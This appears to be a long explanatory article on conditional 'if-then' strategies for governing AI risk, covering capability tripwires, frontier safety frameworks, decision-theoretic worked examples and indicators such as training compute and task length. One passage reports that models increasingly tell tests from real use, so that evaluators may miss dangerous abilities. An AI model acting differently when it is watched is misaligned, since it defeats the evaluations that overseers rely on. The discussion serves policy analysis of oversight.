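# Conditional strategies for AI risk: acting now and adjusting to later evidence

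## What a conditional strategy is and the problem it answers

A conditional strategy for AI risk is a plan, set now, to take a particular action if certain evidence emerges later. Companies, legislatures and funders use these plans because nobody can tell when, or whether, AI models will acquire certain dangerous abilities, and safeguards can take a long time to build. The best-known kind is the if-then commitment, a promise that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, with a delay if they are not ready.

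Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, worked through one such promise about chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still would want to. An AI model that could replace a human expert adviser would make that expertise available to anyone who could use the model. Karnofsky therefore sets his warning point at a model that could coach a malicious user well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines a user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep relevant expertise.

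Once a model has this ability, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development when tests show that a model is close to gaining the ability.

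When Karnofsky wrote, he thought even the best models were not close to this point. Within about a year, this had become harder to judge. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, records that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

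### Why evidence and action fall out of step

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains why finishing the research before regulating could take too long. Nuclear regulators estimate the probability of damage to the reactor core, and drug regulators ask for trials that measure effects on health indicators chosen in advance. But the worry about AI and weapons concerned systems that did not yet exist, so researchers had no incidents from which to estimate frequencies. Solid answers might come only after a dangerous system already existed. Karnofsky thinks that mature risk management could easily take decades, as it did in other industries. Acting first is also risky, because a rule based on poor evidence can obstruct useful technology without removing the danger. Some people cite the field's immaturity as a reason to stop AI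 development until risk management matures, while others cite it as a reason to delay regulation until then.

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His best-known line, reproduced in Edge's essay collection *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), is "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, he continued, change has become costly and slow. People can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them while they can still alter the technology, and Collingridge's point was that this seldom happens. Open-weight AI models, whose weights anyone can download, are an extreme case, because developers cannot recall them after release.

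Collingridge did not think the dilemma was inescapable. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces it to three assumptions, about time, knowledge and the power of the actors involved, and adds that Collingridge himself criticised it and looked for ways to keep a technology controllable. He advised societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies that tolerate error, and to make decisions corrigible, meaning easy to correct if they turn out wrong. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers cite the dilemma much more than they engage with these remedies. A conditional strategy is a similar remedy. It makes late action faster and cheaper, because somebody has already decided what to do and begun to prepare, though it does not improve early knowledge.

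Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". The abilities of the best systems improve from month to month, but evidence about their risks accumulates slowly and major legislation takes years. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Collingridge worried about technology becoming hard to change, but here early rules can become hard to change too. For example, some current rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, or "training compute". Developers have since learned to raise a model's abilities by using more computation while it is answering, which a training compute threshold does not measure. Waiting does not guarantee better evidence either, because Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a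 test from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

### The parts of a conditional plan

A complete plan has six parts, although authors often leave some implicit. The *indicator* is the quantity or event that people watch, such as a test score, training compute or an incident. The *threshold* is the level of the indicator at which action is required. The indicator and threshold together form the *trigger*, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire".

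*Measurement* is the procedure for reading the indicator, and it is rarely simple. In Karnofsky's example, the ideal measurement would compare novices who tried to make and release a weapon with the model's help to novices who tried without it. Nobody could run that experiment, so developers mostly use much easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these tests is unlikely to be able to replace an expert adviser, but doing well is much weaker evidence that it could, since answering questions is only part of the task.

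The *response* is the action that follows the trigger, which in the example is protection against misuse and theft, or a delay. *Binding* is whatever makes the responsible people carry out the response, such as a board of directors, an outside auditor, a statute, or just the embarrassment of breaking a public promise. The last part is a *review date*, when the authors reconsider the other five. Karnofsky expects that many of the early tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning, so a plan without a review date can leave the wrong requirements in place.

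If-then commitments are one of four forms that such plans take. A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so its indicator is the date. Staged regulation increases duties in steps that follow dates, evidence or thresholds. In trigger-based funding, a government or foundation commits money in advance and releases it when a stated condition holds. The forms differ in what happens if nobody acts. If nobody tests a model, an if-then commitment may never take effect, and the model goes on sale without the extra safeguards, whereas a law with a sunset clause lapses if nobody renews it.

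### Waiting, fixed rules and case-by-case decisions

A government that waits postpones both the decision and the preparation. Under a conditional strategy, it decides now and postpones only the action, though running tests and starting to build safeguards still bring some early costs. A fixed rule, such as a law requiring the same protection for the weights of every large model, applies regardless of later evidence. It would guard against a dangerous model but also burden all the harmless ones. Karnofsky argues for the conditional form largely because it avoids burdening harmless models, and the value of this depends on the probabilities and costs involved.

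Deciding case by case is harder to distinguish from a conditional strategy because both respond to evidence, but an outsider can work out the response beforehand only under a conditional strategy. Google DeepMind's first *frontier safety framework*, a developer's published document of capability thresholds and related safeguards, was a borderline case in 2024. It listed capability levels and possible safeguards, but Karnofsky observed that the company reserved the choice of which safeguards would go with which level. OpenAI and Anthropic had specified the match in their own documents.

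Vague wording has much the same effect as open discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' documents, found commitments so vague that readers could hardly predict a company's decisions or determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54 percent, three times the median. Karnofsky defends such vagueness by comparing the early frameworks to the first version of a software product, which a company releases, tries out and improves. He would rather critics asked how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they list as open. This defence is fair for a first draft but weaker for a second or third version, because a promise that nobody can check gives little assurance about what the company will do under pressure.

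### Agreement without a shared forecast

Two people can endorse the same promise to add strong safeguards once a model can coach a weapon-maker, even if one expects that ability next year and the other expects it never to appear. The first expects the promise to bring safeguards soon, while the sceptic expects it to require little more than periodic tests. They only need to agree that the safeguards would be worth having if the ability appeared. Karnofsky hopes for something similar in the debate over open-weight models, where the two sides could ask which abilities would make a release unacceptable instead of arguing about whether such models are good or bad.

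A conditional strategy can have drawbacks both for people worried about AI risk and for sceptics. No test can fully exclude a dangerous ability, and Karnofsky concedes that people who think the risks are huge and imminent may find the approach too lenient. For sceptics, theDRAWBACK is that developers use tests that are easier than the real task, and may act on early signs, so they may have to add safeguards or even pause over a model that would never have done any harm. The two sides may also stop disagreeing about when dangerous abilities will arrive, only to disagree about wording, such as what counts as a "substantial" chance and who gets to judge it.

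The method suits some risks better than others. Karnofsky recommends it where prevention is feasible and important, but doubts that it fits harms that build up through many small incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, makes a similar distinction. It recommends preset capability thresholds where the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, prompt containment for frequent and fast-spreading harms, and sustained monitoring for effects that accumulate slowly.

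### Origins and present reach

Managers of fisheries, forests and rivers have long practised adaptive management, in which they treat a policy as an experiment and revise it as monitoring results come in. Under deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities, planners decide in advance which signs would make them switch from one course of action to another. In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, collaborated with Karnofsky on a proposal that AI developers publish policies of this kind. Anthropic announced the first that September, and OpenAI followed in December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Four more companies joined later.

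METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The twelve frameworks differ in how much of a conditional plan they contain.

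| Part of the plan | Element in METR's comparison | Frameworks with it, of 12 | Developers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Measurement | Tests that aim to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Measurement | Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Response | Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
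| Response | Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Response | Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Binding | Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| Review | Policy on updates | 12 | None |

Only six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) combine capability thresholds with conditions for halting both deployment and development. This count depends on METR's reading, since Bengio and colleagues also find graded risk levels in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. It can also become outdated quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy later than the one compared here, beginning with version 3.0 in February 2026.

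Frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Large frontier developers, the biggest of the companies that train the most capable models, must now publish and follow a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law leaves much of the framework's content to developers. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, praises it for preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures. By December 2025, more than two dozen companies had also signed a code of practice that supports compliance with the European Union's AI Act. For each risk the code covers, signatories must define measurable tiers,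 including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

Governments are less prepared to check any of this. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements in areas such as deployment control and incident reporting.

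## When acting now and adjusting later beats acting or waiting

Sparing harmless models the burden of strict safeguards has drawbacks. Somebody must pay for preparation and tests, the tests will miss some dangers, and the people who made the promise may not keep it. Economists have two measures that help to judge whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks.

### Value of information and option value

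The *value of information* is how much better a decision is expected to turn out because evidence arrives before it. For someone who wants to keep expected cost low, the formula is:

V = minₐ E[C(a)] − E[ minₐ E[C(a) | s] ]

Here C(a) is the cost of action a, s is the evidence, and E is the expected value, the probability-weighted average over all possibilities. V is the expected cost of the best action chosen without the evidence, minus the expected cost when the decision-maker sees the evidence before choosing. V is never negative, because the decision-maker can ignore the evidence and do what they would have done without it.

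*Option value* is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, uses the term "quasi-option value" for what a decision-maker gains by postponing an irreversible step in order to learn more. This gain exists only where uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn occur together. As a formula:

O = K₀ − K₁

K₀ is the lowest expected cost of holding off if no new evidence will come, and K₁ is the lowest expected cost of holding off if new evidence will come.

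### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of AI risk. Suppose that the next generation of AI models is dangerous with probability 0.3, and that the danger does 60 units of harm if nobody stops it. Restricting the models costs 10 units and, if done in time, prevents all the harm. A government can spend 2 units now on monitoring and preparation, so that it is ready to act when a warning signal appears. The signal appears in 80 percent of dangerous cases and in 10 percent of safe cases, where it is a *false alarm*. A danger that produces no signal is a *miss*.

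| Strategy | Preparation | Expected cost of restricting | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Restrict now | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Prepare, then respond to the signal | 2 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 8.7 |
| Wait unprepared, then respond late | 0 | 3.1 | 10.8 | 13.9 |

Preparing now and restricting only if the signal appears gives the lowest average loss. Out of 100 situations, 30 would be dangerous, and the signal would appear in 24 of those and in 7 of the 70 safe ones. The government would restrict in those 31 situations, which adds 3.1 to the average loss per situation. The six dangerous situations without a signal add another 3.6.

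In the last row, an unprepared government is assumed to receive the same warning at no cost but to respond too late to prevent more than half the harm. It saves 2 on preparation but suffers 7.2 more in expected harm. Both governments have the same evidence, so the difference is due entirely to preparation.

If preparation and monitoring were free, the prepared plan would cost 6.7. Without a signal, the best choice is to restrict now, which costs 10, so the information is worth 3.3. Preparation and monitoring cost 2, which leaves the government 1.3 better off. A perfect signal would be worth 7, because the government would restrict only in the 30 percent of cases that require it.

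The option value is also 3.3, since a government that held off without expecting to learn anything would eventually restrict at a cost of 10. But option value and the value of information are distinct, as Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value*, and they are not always equal. For example, holding off may have a cost of its own, such as lost business, and a government that expected no evidence might have let the models go ahead immediately. Part of the option value then only offsets the cost of holding off, so the value of information is smaller.

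### How sensitive the result is

The example assumes that the government always restricts when the signal appears. Let q be the plan's *reliability*, the probability that the promised response follows once the trigger is met. When the response fails, the government saves the cost of restricting but suffers the harm from the dangers it detected. The expected cost becomes:

2 + 3.6 + 3.1q + 14.4(1 − q) = 20 − 11.3q

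The plan beats restricting now only if q, the government's reliability in keeping its promise, exceeds about 0.885. A government that keeps its promise four times out of five would have done better to restrict at the start. Below a reliability of about 0.18, the plan is worse than doing nothing, because the government pays for preparations that it hardly ever uses. The 0.885 threshold is hard to meet because commercial pressure and competition can easily reduce reliability.

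The other assumptions have break-even values too. In the following table, each quantity changes while the rest stay as they were.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Value at which the prepared plan beats restricting now |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 100% | Above 88.5% |
| Dangers that the signal catches | 80% | Above 71.3% |
| False alarms in safe cases | 10% | Below 28.6% |
| Share of harm that a response prevents | 100% | Above 91.0% |
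| Cost of preparation and monitoring | 2 | Below 3.3 |
| Probability of danger | 30% | Below 36.8% |
| Harm | 60 | Below 81.7 |

Either a signal that catches only 75 percent of dangers or a reliability of only 90 percent would be acceptable alone, but together they raise the expected cost to 10.5. False alarms hurt the plan less than misses, because a false alarm costs 10 and a miss costs a net 50. This ratio also affects how sensitive a trigger should be.

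People with different forecasts can support the same conditional strategy only if their forecasts fall between its break-even probabilities. In the example, the prepared plan beats the other three strategies only if the probability of danger is between about 8 and 37 percent. Someone who puts it at 2 percent would rather not prepare, and someone who puts it at 60 percent would restrict immediately. Cheaper monitoring would extend the range to lower probabilities, and a signal that missed fewer dangers would extend it to higher ones.

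### Irreversible steps

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave the classic argument for delaying an irreversible action. They considered wild land that people could develop but never restore. If people will later learn more about the benefits of preserving it, leaving it alone today has extra value, which is left out of calculations that ignore this learning. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year. Releasing an AI model's weights has the same structure, since the model's developer can postpone the release but not undo it.

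Precautions can be irreversible as well. Early AI rules, for example, can become entrenched. Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy*, notes that several economists used irreversibility to argue for doing less about climate change at first, because cutting emissions requires long-lived equipment and a society cannot recover the money if the problem turns out to be mild. The most general theoretical result Webster cites is Larry Epstein's from 1980, which showed that the prospect of learning can justify either more or less of an irreversible activity, depending on how the marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) changes as the activity grows. Irreversibility alone therefore does not settle whether to be cautious, and the decision-maker has to ask which mistake would be harder to undo.

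Both sides of the argument tend to overlook Webster's point that expecting to learn more should affect today's choice only if that choice changes the marginal cost of a later one. In his model, a government chooses emissions x₁ now and x₂ later, and the later costs are C₂. If today's choice has no such effect (∂²C₂/∂x₁∂x₂ = 0), the government should choose the same x₁ whether or not the uncertainty will be resolved. Preparation for AI risk meets Webster's condition for learning to matter, because money spent on safeguards today changes how much harm a later restriction can prevent.

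Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land, as Hanemann (1985) explained in *Quasi-Option Value*. If people can learn about a technology only by using it, waiting may teach them little.

### Acting before learning in climate policy

Climate economists had to advise governments that would learn more later but could not wait until they knew everything. They distinguished "learn, then act" problems, in which scientists settle the facts before the government chooses, from "act, then learn" problems, in which the government takes a first step under uncertainty and revises its policy afterwards. Manne and Richels, in *Buying Greenhouse Insurance*, treated early emission cuts as a kind of insurance. Webster describes their work as comparing choices under certainty with choices under uncertainty that is later resolved.

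Studies of this kind often recommended only modest early cuts, since governments could tighten their policies if the news was bad. Yohe (2018), in *Hedging and tolerable windows*, reports that a group of modellers found that hedging against unlikely but extreme outcomes raised the efficient carbon tax only slightly. In Yohe's own results, however, unusually severe early cuts seemed justified when the aim was to stay within strict limits on both the speed and the amount of warming, because meeting those limits later could become extremely expensive. A policymaker who regards some outcome as unacceptable should therefore expect to do more at the start than one who minimises average cost.

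Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger (1992), in *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change*, compared a moderate policy for 1992 to 2002 that relied on energy conservation with an aggressive one that also switched to other fuels. Either would be followed by a least-cost policy to keep warming below a chosen target. They repeated the calculation for four values of climate sensitivity, the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide.

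| Climate sensitivity | Moderate start is cheaper if the target is above |
|---|---|
| 4.5 °C | 2.9 °C |
| 2.5 °C | 2.1 °C |
| 1.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 0.5 °C | 0.9 °C |

For a target of 2 °C, the aggressive start would be cheaper if the climate sensitivity was 2.5 or 4.5 °C, and the moderate start would be cheaper if it was 1.5 °C or less. The right first step thus depended on both the climate sensitivity, which was unknown, and the target, which was a political choice. Lempert and Hammitt (1993) used this approach in *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare* to advise that research into emission-reducing technologies, institutional reform and technical aid to developing countries mattered more in the near term than committing to specific targets and timetables.

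The method applies to AI better than the finding that modest early action is enough. Greenhouse gases accumulate over many decades, so a few years of emissions change the total only slightly. AI systems can improve noticeably within months, so a delay that would barely matter in a climate model could use up all the time available to respond.

### Models of AI adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents one of the first economic models of how quickly a society should adopt a promising but possibly dangerous technology. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case the damage grows with its capabilities. Some sectors that have switched will not be able to switch back. Society learns simply because time passes, and each year without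 a disaster makes it more optimistic. If μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then μ changes at the rate −λμ(1 − μ).

When the possible damage is large, a sector should switch once the immediate gain in output exceeds μ × λ × η × L, where η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back and L is the discounted loss from being stuck. The sectors with the least potential for harm therefore switch first, and others follow as μ falls. Adoption typically starts slowly and accelerates only once society is fairly sure that there will be no disaster.

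In a numerical example, the initial probability of disaster is 20 percent, and a disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability would fall to about 8 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because it increases the damage a disaster would do and makes the long-run benefits so large that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the potential damage is small, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Firms in the model switch too early because they bear only part of the damage, so the government has a reason to intervene.

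These results depend on the assumption that society learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaced this with "learning by doing", in which harm becomes visible only through real use. Suppose that AI brings a benefit b in each of two periods and, with probability μ, also causes damage d that is greater than b. The more widely people adopt AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the damage. If they can reverse the adoption, and δ is the weight they give to the second period, full adoption at the start is worthwhile when:

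b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, a society that could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the probability of damage was below 25 percent. If it could learn, it would adopt AI at probabilities up to about 39 percent. Between those two thresholds, it accepts an expected loss in the first period to make a better-informed choice in the second.

If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic society in Gans's model becomes more cautious, because it would have to live with any damage it discovered. A pessimistic society that would otherwise have avoided AI may adopt a little as an experiment. Gans calls the kind of learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning", because researchers can do it without putting the technology on the market. Lab learning never gives a reason to speed up adoption, and it favours delay if adoption is irreversible and the society is optimistic.

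The two models mostly describe different kinds of harm. Gans considers risks such as job losses and misinformation, and observes that laboratory tests cannot show how students or social media users will change their behaviour over time. Tests before release are the obvious way to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because learning this from real use would be too dangerous. A government could sensibly allow early use in schools while requiring strict tests for weapons-related abilities.

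*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. A company chooses how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but may care less about harm to others or gain more from success. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology itself, given its own information, makes that pace the legal maximum, and updates it as evidence arrives. This "adaptive speed limit" gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however far its interests diverge from society's, within the range the model allows. If the company goes more slowly than the limit, it does so because it sees value in waiting for more evidence, and this caution also benefits society.

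Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if there are finitely many technology levels, this is the only policy that offers the same guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it midway. That is attractive in a conditional strategy. But the model assumes the regulator can enforce a cap perfectly, which no government can do for AI development worldwide. None of these papers tests its assumptions against data on AI, so they are more useful for identifying which facts matter than for deciding how fast AI should spread.

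### When later evidence is worthless

Evidence has no value if no finding would change the decision. In the worked example, a signal raises the probability of danger from 30 to 77 percent, and the absence of a signal lowers it to about 9 percent. If the harm were below about 13 units, restriction would not be worthwhile even after a signal. If the harm were above 115, the government should restrict even without a signal, because the remaining 9 percent chance would be too dangerous. In either case, the government might as well decide now. Likewise, test results have no value for a company's launch decision if it will launch its model regardless.

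Evidence that comes too late is equally useless. If the signal appears only after all the harm has happened, the prepared plan costs 23.1, more than the 18 for doing nothing, because the government pays for both preparation and a pointless restriction. The response could come too late if a model's abilities jumped past the threshold between two tests, or if the safeguards took too long to build after the warning. In the table of break-even values, the response must still prevent 91 percent of the harm, which leaves little room for delay.

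### Pausing at once

Some people want to stop AI development now instead of waiting for a trigger. A 2023 open letter quoted by Gans called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. In the worked example, restricting now is the right choice for anyone who puts the probability of danger above 37 percent or the harm above 82 units. Someone who considers human extinction a realistic possibility would set the harm much higher. Doubt about reliability leads even people with more moderate views of the danger to the same conclusion.

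Supporters of early restrictions also argue that laws and treaties take years to negotiate, so a government that begins only when a test reveals danger will probably finish too late. They think measures such as liability for harm or limits on new data centres could slow development somewhat now and make it easier to slow it further later. Some complain that talented people have worked on evaluations and company promises when they could have been persuading lawmakers.

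Defenders of conditional pauses reply that a pause in 2023 would have come too early, stopping work on models that posed little catastrophic risk and depriving safety researchers of more capable models to study. They also doubt that an immediate pause had enough political support, whereas testing and safeguards are at least part of company practice and some legislation. Their case is strong for 2023 but weakens as models approach dangerous abilities, because researchers can learn less before the risk arrives.

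The worked example also makes an immediate pause look better than it is, because it assumes that a restriction prevents all the harm. A six-month pause only postpones the harm unless people use the time to learn or build something. The case for a pause is stronger if time alone brings information, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and weaker if information comes from using the technology, as in Gans's. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that going slowly also gives people time to develop defences and institutions, even if they learn nothing new about the danger.

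A possible compromise is to build the ability to pause AI development now and decide later whether to use it. In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommend preparations that would do little damage if the risks proved small, including more transparency about automated AI research, more expertise in government, and technology for verifying what other countries are doing. They fear that an unprepared government would resort to crude measures in a crisis. They also want to extend the American lead in AI, but this is harder to call low-regret because it could require faster development.

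### Measures that help in every scenario

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both an immediate pause and plans built around the arrival of superintelligence. They regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, whose economic and social effects will take decades to unfold. They argue that if this view is right, drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make matters much worse. They want policymakers to reduce uncertainty and, above all, to strengthen resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, through measures such as better cybersecurity and protection against disease outbreaks.

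Resilience has a practical advantage over a conditional strategy because it requires no agreed threshold and no promise about future conduct. In the worked example, a measure that halves the harm from any danger would be worth 1.8 to a government with a perfectly reliable plan, because it would halve only the harm from misses. The measure would be worth 5.4 if the plan were 50 percent reliable, and 9 if there were no plan. A government should therefore spend more on resilience when it has less trust in its tests or its own resolve.

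Such measures can also change how much a society needs to learn. Gans treats investments in harm reduction as insurance. When people learn by doing and can reverse adoption, Gans finds that these investments weaken the case for adopting quickly to discover problems. If the investments keep the damage small, there is less to gain from finding it early.

Resilience can't fully replace prevention, because some harms are much easier to defend against than others. Fist and Khan argue that defenders can use AI to find and repair software weaknesses before attackers exploit them, but may not be able to develop or distribute protection against an engineered virus in time. A government can greatly reduce the damage from cyberattacks by preparing for them, but the threat of engineered viruses gives it a stronger reason to restrict dangerous models before anyone can misuse them.

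## Choosing what to measure

In the worked example, the signal caught 80 percent of dangers and gave few false alarms. Nobody has such a signal for AI, so planners have to choose among imperfect indicators. These differ in how early they give a reading, who can check it and how closely it tracks the danger.

| Indicator | What it measures | When a reading arrives | Who can check it | Main weakness |
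|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Before training | The developer; outsiders roughly | Developers get more ability from the same compute over time |
| Capability evaluations | Performance on tests of a dangerous skill | During or after training | The developer and testers with access | Most tests are easier than the real task |
| Length of tasks completed | Human working time of tasks the model can do | After training | The developer and testers with access | Testers run out of hard tasks |
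| Incidents | Harm or near-harm in use | Usually after release | Anyone affected, if a reporting system exists | The warning comes late |
| AI's share of AI research | Work that AI does, or how much it speeds research up | During internal use | Mostly the developer | No agreed unit |
| Prediction loss | How well a model predicts unseen text | During training | Anyone with the model and the test text | Nobody knows which abilities come with which score |

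### Training compute

A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters in the model, N, by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in its training text, D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, and California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model.

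Training compute is the earliest indicator available, because a developer knows its compute budget before training begins. Outsiders can estimate it roughly from the number of chips and the length of the run. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability started at 10²⁶ operations and halved four times, a model with that ability would fall below the European threshold.

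*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It mentions the number of users as an alternative metric, which measures a model's reach instead of its ability, and advises policymakers to be ready to replace a metric as well as update its threshold. Compute is most useful for deciding which developers must run further tests, and is a poor basis for deciding that a particular model is dangerous.

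### From field experiments to question sets

A capability evaluation tests for the dangerous skill itself. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) ranks the possible tests for weapons advice from the most informative to the most practical. The most informative is an ideal experiment with novices and a real weapon, which nobody can run. In the next, volunteers attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work but involve harmless substitutes. These trials are expensive and slow.

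The next option uses a human expert to play the part of a future AI adviser. Some volunteers can message the expert, while a control group cannot. The study doesn't measure any AI model, but it shows where novices get stuck and when advice helps, and testers can turn the conversations into quick automated tests. It also tests the theory behind the trigger, because if novices fail even with a real expert's help, an AI model of equal skill is probably less dangerous than people feared.

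Question sets about biology and chemistry are at the bottom. They are reassuring only while models do badly on them, and some models no longer do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk.

Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that developers could in principle run within a year or so and use for important decisions. In one, a model would have to guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in practice, but the developer would have no practical test left that could show this, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume that the danger may well be real and act. A limit eval also helps developers choose simpler tests.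 Any skill that a model would need to pass the limit eval is worth testing separately, because a model that lacks the skill would fail the whole task.

### Criteria for a tripwire capability

Before designing any test, someone has to decide which abilities deserve one. Karnofsky sets five criteria for a tripwire capability:

- A model with the ability would plausibly endanger society if its developer released it without special safeguards.
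- Reducing the risk could require difficult safeguards. If cheap ones are enough, the developer should simply add them.
- The possible damage is very high: a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a limit eval.
- The ability might emerge relatively soon.

The damage criterion accounts for how society would respond, so it excludes some harms that would otherwise qualify. For example, AI could help criminals commit fraud on a large scale, but early cases would lead banks to improve their detection before losses became enormous.

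Six candidates remain, the first three being that a model could advise a non-expert on making a chemical or biological weapon, help a moderately resourced state develop far more destructive ones, or raise such a state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services. A model could also find software vulnerabilities at a dramatically higher rate, make professional persuasion far cheaper, or automate AI research. Karnofsky admits that the case for very high damage is weaker for the two cyber abilities. He relied on informal damage estimates and on conversations with companies, government institutes and other experts. He also discloses that his wife is Anthropic's president. His criteria are easier to defend than his list, because nobody had published an in-depth analysis of the underlying threats when he wrote.

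### Task length and the limits of a test

METR's *time horizon* compresses many test results into one number. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task in a collection, mostly of software work, and fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

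*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The horizon is an attractive indicator because laypeople can understand the unit and planners can extrapolate the trend. If the horizon doubles every four months, 12 hours becomes 96 hours within a year.

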